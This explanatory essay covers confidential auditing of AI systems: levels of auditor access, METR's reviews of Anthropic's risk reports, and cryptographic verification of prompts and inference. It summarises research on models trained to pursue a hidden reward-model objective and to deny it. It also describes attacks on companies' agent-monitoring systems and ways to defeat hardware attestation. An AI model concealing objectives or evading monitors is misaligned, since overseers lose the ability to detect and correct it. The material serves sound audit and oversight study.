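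The North American clause lets a regulator or court require a company to hand over its code for a specific investigation, inspection or legal proceeding, provided the code is protected from unauthorised disclosure. A Canadian judge could therefore order an American company to produce its code for a trial, but a Canadian law that made every company deposit its code before selling anything would probably break the agreement. The EU's agreements with Japan and the United Kingdom contain comparable clauses. The AI Act requires a reasoned request about a particular system, which seems to fit the exceptions in those clauses.

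It is unclear whether these clauses protect system prompts. Like source code, a prompt consists of instructions that people can read, but the program is not built from it. The question matters less when public bodies buy AI systems, because the North American agreement's digital trade chapter does not apply to government procurement. A government can require access to a system's code or prompt in the contract.

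## Can auditors examine a system without making it public?

Outside auditors can examine an AI system in confidence, and several did so in 2026. How much they learn depends on what the company lets them see and change. Readers of their reports have to take many of the findings on trust, because the evidence stays with the company. Cryptography can let readers verify some claims themselves, but mainly claims about which prompt or model was in use.

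### What can an auditor learn at each level of access?

Some auditors can only submit inputs and read the outputs. At the invented benefits office, such an auditor could discover that something was wrong by comparing applications with and without a loan, but only if they thought to test for loans. Even then, the comparison would not show whether the prompt, the handbook or the model caused the problem.

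An auditor who can also read and change the prompt and settings can find the cause much more easily. The auditor could delete the line about deposits, rerun the same applications with the randomness turned down, and see whether the gap disappears. xAI's engineers used this method to find the three lines they blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts. This much access will often be enough for a dispute about a single decision.

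Training data and internal records contain facts that auditors could not learn by running the system. In Idaho, the participants' lawyers learned from the department's data that it had built its budget tool from a fifth of its records. Records may also show that a company knew about failed tests or complaints, and why it made past changes.

An auditor with the weights can study the model's internal activity while it answers and calculate which small changes to an input would make a bad answer more likely. The auditor can also train the model further to see whether a suppressed behaviour comes back. These methods are mostly useful for finding hidden or rare behaviour.

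### The case against relying on code or outputs alone

Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey and colleagues argued in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a decision process is fair. It isn't sufficient because even experts can miss what a program will do with unusual inputs, and because outsiders can't tell whether the published code is the code that ran. In the American lottery for immigrant visas, one of their examples, even flawless code for a random draw would not prove that officials ran it only once rather than repeating it until they liked the winners.

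"Accountable Algorithms" argues that disclosure isn't necessary because an agency can prove some facts about a program while keeping it secret. The agency would commit to the program in advance, in a form it couldn't alter later, and then prove for each decision that it had followed the program. This establishes "procedural regularity", which means that the same rule, fixed beforehand, applied to everyone. A benefits office could pass that test while wrongly counting every loan as income, so somebody still has to read or test the rule to find out whether it is right.

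In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) considered how to audit models whose rules nobody wrote down. They argued that tests of outputs can't cover the enormous range of possible inputs, reveal little about why a model fails, and can give false reassurance. They wanted auditors to have the weights, training data, documentation and internal test results. To address concerns about leaks, they proposed combining remote access, secure rooms and legal agreements.

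### An experiment with a hidden objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) had auditors with different access examine the same model. The researchers had given the model a secret aim of getting high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting some of these biases, and it also exploited others it had only read about. They also trained it not to admit its aim.

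Four teams who knew none of this then looked for anything worrying about the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data worked out the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages, failed. The successful teams noticed odd answers, searched the training data for an explanation, and used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into patterns that are easier to interpret.

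This fits what Casper and colleagues had argued, but four teams are too few to establish it. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was still a one in four chance that it would be the restricted team. The teams may also have differed in skill. All three winners had both weights and data, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. The data was also unusually helpful because it described the biases in plain English. A text search would have found no such description in the number sequences that made a model favor owls.

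*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger successor, gives some reason to doubt the value of access to weights. It contains 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as a secret political loyalty, that the models don't disclose when asked. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools. It did best with tools that needed only the models' outputs, particularly those that used other models to write many varied prompts. Tools for examining the models' internals sometimes helped, but less. The agent may have used these tools badly, and they will probably improve. For now, an auditor who can't get everything might do better to ask for the records than for the weights.

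Auditors who have access to the software around a model can also find vulnerabilities quickly. *Updates*, a list of work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, includes two exercises from 2026 in which outsiders attacked the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents. One METR employee spent three weeks on Anthropic's system, and another spent three weeks on OpenAI's with someone from Redwood Research. Both exercises uncovered several new vulnerabilities.

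### What METR learned from confidential evidence

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best public evidence of what confidential access adds. Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models and has shown METR fuller internal versions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August 2026 report's claim that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

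The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public report would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring. METR could correct this without publishing the examples, but readers still can't judge how much weaker the monitoring is.

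In an earlier review, METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report had mistakenly counted a missing answer in an internal survey as a "no". METR thought the report's evidence was inadequate but accepted its conclusion because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its reviewers also had access to five passages missing from the public report and to Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

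The reviewers' third correction concerned emphasis. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and Anthropic added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The public sentence may have been accurate, but it leaves a different impression from the private estimate.

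### Who chooses the auditor, and who can redact the report?

Companies have been loosening their terms for auditors. In a pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the access included the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. For the October review, Anthropic could still have vetoed publication or redacted anything, though it did neither.

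Anthropic announced more generous terms on 15 October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR staff now have employee-like access and will publish their results. Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops and desks, and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk team. Anthropic says it cannot release all the evidence itself because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic may redact customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, among other things. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

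OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. It announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | What the auditor sees | Who decides on publication | What the company may remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's October 2026 review | Anthropic | One internal risk report | METR, subject to Anthropic's veto | Anything |
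| METR staff inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Roughly what its own risk team sees | METR | Narrow categories set in advance |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | The assessor, though OpenAI can request a delay | Confidential information |

The right to redact probably matters more than the right to veto, because the public will notice a veto if it knows a review is under way. METR's first long assessment inside Anthropic shows how much a company can remove without a veto. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked there for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic redacted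 most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

According to METR's accompanying review, Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" in it, a much broader category than those announced in October. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, which is useful because readers at least learn where the published argument is incomplete.

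A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about these redactions. Pip White, who heads the company's British and Irish business, replied in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White refused to supply the full report or the missing information because it could help other developers move faster, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The commercial argument is believable for data about research speed, but it doesn't explain why a few committee members could not read the report in confidence, as defence experts have read forensic code under protective orders.

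Critics also doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that some of its staff have close social ties to AI companies, that it has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. An accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw. METR can partly answer these objections, since it disclosed the ties itself, took no payment for the assessment and has published criticism of Anthropic. But an auditor that needs the company's permission to return has a reason to be lenient, and this applies to every arrangement in the table. By contrast, a defence expert in a criminal case works for the person who disputes the result, and a regulator under the EU's AI Act doesn't need the company's permission.

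Cotra (2026) raises a different objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that verification requires a clear claim and a settled method, and that the study of whether AI systems might escape human control has neither. She therefore wants companies to publish more of the evidence so that researchers can argue over what it means. Her argument is persuasive for catastrophic risk but applies less to the benefits office, because whether a loan counts as income has a known answer that any competent auditor could check.

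Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeatable tests would also help with the problem of trust, because a second auditor could run them and compare results. But each additional auditor is another possible source of leaks. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and probed its systems, although it believed they got nothing sensitive. This risk is a good reason to let auditors work on the company's computers and take very little away.

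### How a published hash can identify a prompt

An auditor who reviews a decision months later needs to know that the prompt they are shown is the one the system used that day. A cryptographic hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from a text, can provide much of that assurance without making the prompt public. The widely used SHA-256 function always produces a fingerprint of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the text changes about half of those bits. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a long, unpredictable text from its fingerprint or to find two texts with the same one. Finding such a pair by trial and error would take about 2^128 attempts, a 39-digit number.

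The benefits office could use a hash like this:

1. Before the assistant goes live, the office puts the exact prompt, the settings and the model's version in one file and adds a long random number.
2. It computes the file's hash and publishes it with the date in a place it can't edit later, such as a newspaper or a public log that another organisation runs.
3. Whenever it changes anything in the file, it publishes a new hash before using the new version.
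4. The log of each decision records which hash applied.
5. If an applicant appeals, the office gives the file to an auditor, who computes its hash and compares it with the one published before the decision.

If the two match, the file is the same one the office had on the date of publication. Without the random number, someone who knew the rest of the file and suspected that the deposit rule had one of two wordings could hash both versions and see which one matched the published hash.

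The procedure requires almost no resources, but a dishonest office could still get around it. It could publish two hashes and later reveal the file that looked better, so the rules must allow only one hash per system at a time. It could also publish the hash of a good prompt and run a bad one, because the hash proves only that the office had the prompt, not that it used it. An auditor might catch this by rerunning logged cases, if the old model is still available.

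### What secure hardware adds

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. When the program starts, the chip hashes it and signs the hash with a secret key that depends on the manufacturer. If the program also checks the prompt and weights against published hashes before loading them, the signature links those files to the running system. The auditor only has to check the signature and compare the hashes.

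Confidential computing doesn't slow a model down much. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested Nvidia's H100 chips and found a slowdown of less than 7 per cent for most typical queries, and almost none for larger models.

The main weakness is physical access. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025) showed in *TEE.fail* that equipment costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, could extract the secret keys that recent processors use to certify their sealed areas. Someone with such a key can sign false statements about what a machine is running. Manufacturers largely treat such attacks as outside the scope of their chips' protection. That may be reasonable for defending against remote hackers, but in an audit the organisation under suspicion may well own the machine and have physical access to it.

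### What zero-knowledge proofs add

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it or requiring anyone to trust a chip. The provider commits to its weights once, which is rather like publishing a hash of them. It can then send an answer with a proof that those weights produced it, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

It may seem odd that checking a calculation can be so much cheaper than doing it. A simple relative of the methods in these proofs shows how. Language models spend most of their effort multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a provider says that table A times table B equals table C, and each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way takes a billion small multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random column of 1,000 numbers, called r, and test whether

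A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes only three million. If C is wrong anywhere, the two sides will almost certainly differ, and the provider can't prepare for the test because it doesn't know r in advance. Real proof systems apply similar random checks to the whole calculation and use more random values to hide the weights.

Until recently, these proofs were too slow to be practical for large models. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* cites a 2025 figure of 150 seconds per token (word fragment) on one processor core for a model with 8 billion parameters. A newer system from the company Attestable runs on a single H100 chip, but it handles at most about 16,000 tokens and must round the numbers in the model's multiplications.

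FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with academic and industry collaborators, is much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that it lets users confirm which model answered them, in case a routing service has substituted a cheaper one or an attacker has altered the text. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. The figures come from Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*:

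| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once per model |
| Producing proofs on one H100 | About 110 tokens per second |
| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | About 19 megabytes |
| Checking that proof | 17 to 21 seconds |
| Computing power compared with ordinary use | About 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

A factor of 72 rules out proving every answer of a popular chatbot, but it would be manageable for the benefits office. An application with 50 kilobytes of text is roughly 12,500 tokens. If the speed stays the same for longer inputs, proving the results for a year's 10,000 applications would take one chip about two weeks. If the provider kept the weights and the exact input, it could instead wait for an appeal and prove only the disputed result, which would take about two minutes.

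A busier service could supply proofs for only a random sample of its answers. Suppose the provider secretly used a cheaper model for 500 answers, and an auditor later demanded proofs for a random one in 100 of all answers. The chance of the sample missing all 500 is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent. The provider would have to record its answers before learning which ones the auditor had picked.

Faster methods exist if the auditor can accept weaker guarantees. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes one that was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method of the time on a model with 7 billion parameters. FlashProve's designers proved its protocol sound with a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments. But as Pogorelec notes, they don't promise that the paper, the formally proved version and the running code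 all match, so a person still has to compare them.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof of this kind would show that specific weights produced a given output from a given input. It wouldn't show that the input was true, so a decision based on a misread bank statement would pass. It also wouldn't rule out a hidden objective, since the model that favored chocolate could have had a valid proof for every recipe. If the model's answers vary, an office could run an application ten times and keep the one refusal, with a valid proof attached. To prevent this, the office would have to fix the random numbers in advance and log every run. Kroll and colleagues raised the same concern about lotteries.

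None of these methods can prove that a prompt is fair. The benefits office's prompt wrongly tells the assistant to count every deposit as income, yet its hash would match, the chip would sign it, and a zero-knowledge proof would confirm that the assistant had received that instruction. The checks would prove that the applicant was refused because of this rule without detecting that the rule was wrong.

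An office could in principle prove something more useful without revealing the prompt, such as that the applicant's score stays the same with and without the loan. Failure to produce that proof would suggest that the loan affects the score. But somebody first has to suspect that loans are the problem and state that suspicion precisely. "Fair" is not precise enough, and people disagree about what it means.

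### Does an auditor's finding help someone who cannot see the evidence?

A confidential audit can help people affected by a system a great deal if its findings are specific. Suppose an auditor reports that a benefits office's AI assistant counted loans as income between March and September. An applicant refused in June can cite that finding on appeal without seeing the prompt, because the scheme's published rules exclude loans from income. A report that the assistant matched experienced caseworkers' judgments in 97 per cent of cases would hardly help the same applicant, who may be among the other 3 per cent. It might even harm the appeal if the official hearing it treated the figure as proof that the refusal was right.

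An auditor, like a judge who reviews material in camera, doesn't know about the sister's loan. An applicant would get much more from a confidential audit if they could ask the auditor questions, such as whether a 300 deposit had lowered the score, instead of only reading the published summary. The auditor could answer that question by running the file twice, with and without the deposit, and the answer would reveal very little about the rest of the prompt.

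A finding against the applicant is harder to deal with, because an applicant who is told only that the auditor found no error can't tell whether the auditor tested loans at all. The report should at least list the tests and the version of the system. It would also help if the auditor stated, as METR does, whether its conclusions depend on redacted evidence. The applicant's lawyer could then ask a judge to look at any decisive evidence missing from the report.

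Someone also has to be able to act on what the auditor finds. In *Ellis*, the protective order restricted whatever the expert learned from TrueAllele's code to that case. METR can publish a warning about Anthropic but can't make the company change anything. An auditor who found the benefits office's error about loans would need the power to have old refusals reopened, or a duty to tell someone who has that power. Otherwise the office could correct the prompt quietly, and the people it had already refused would never find out.
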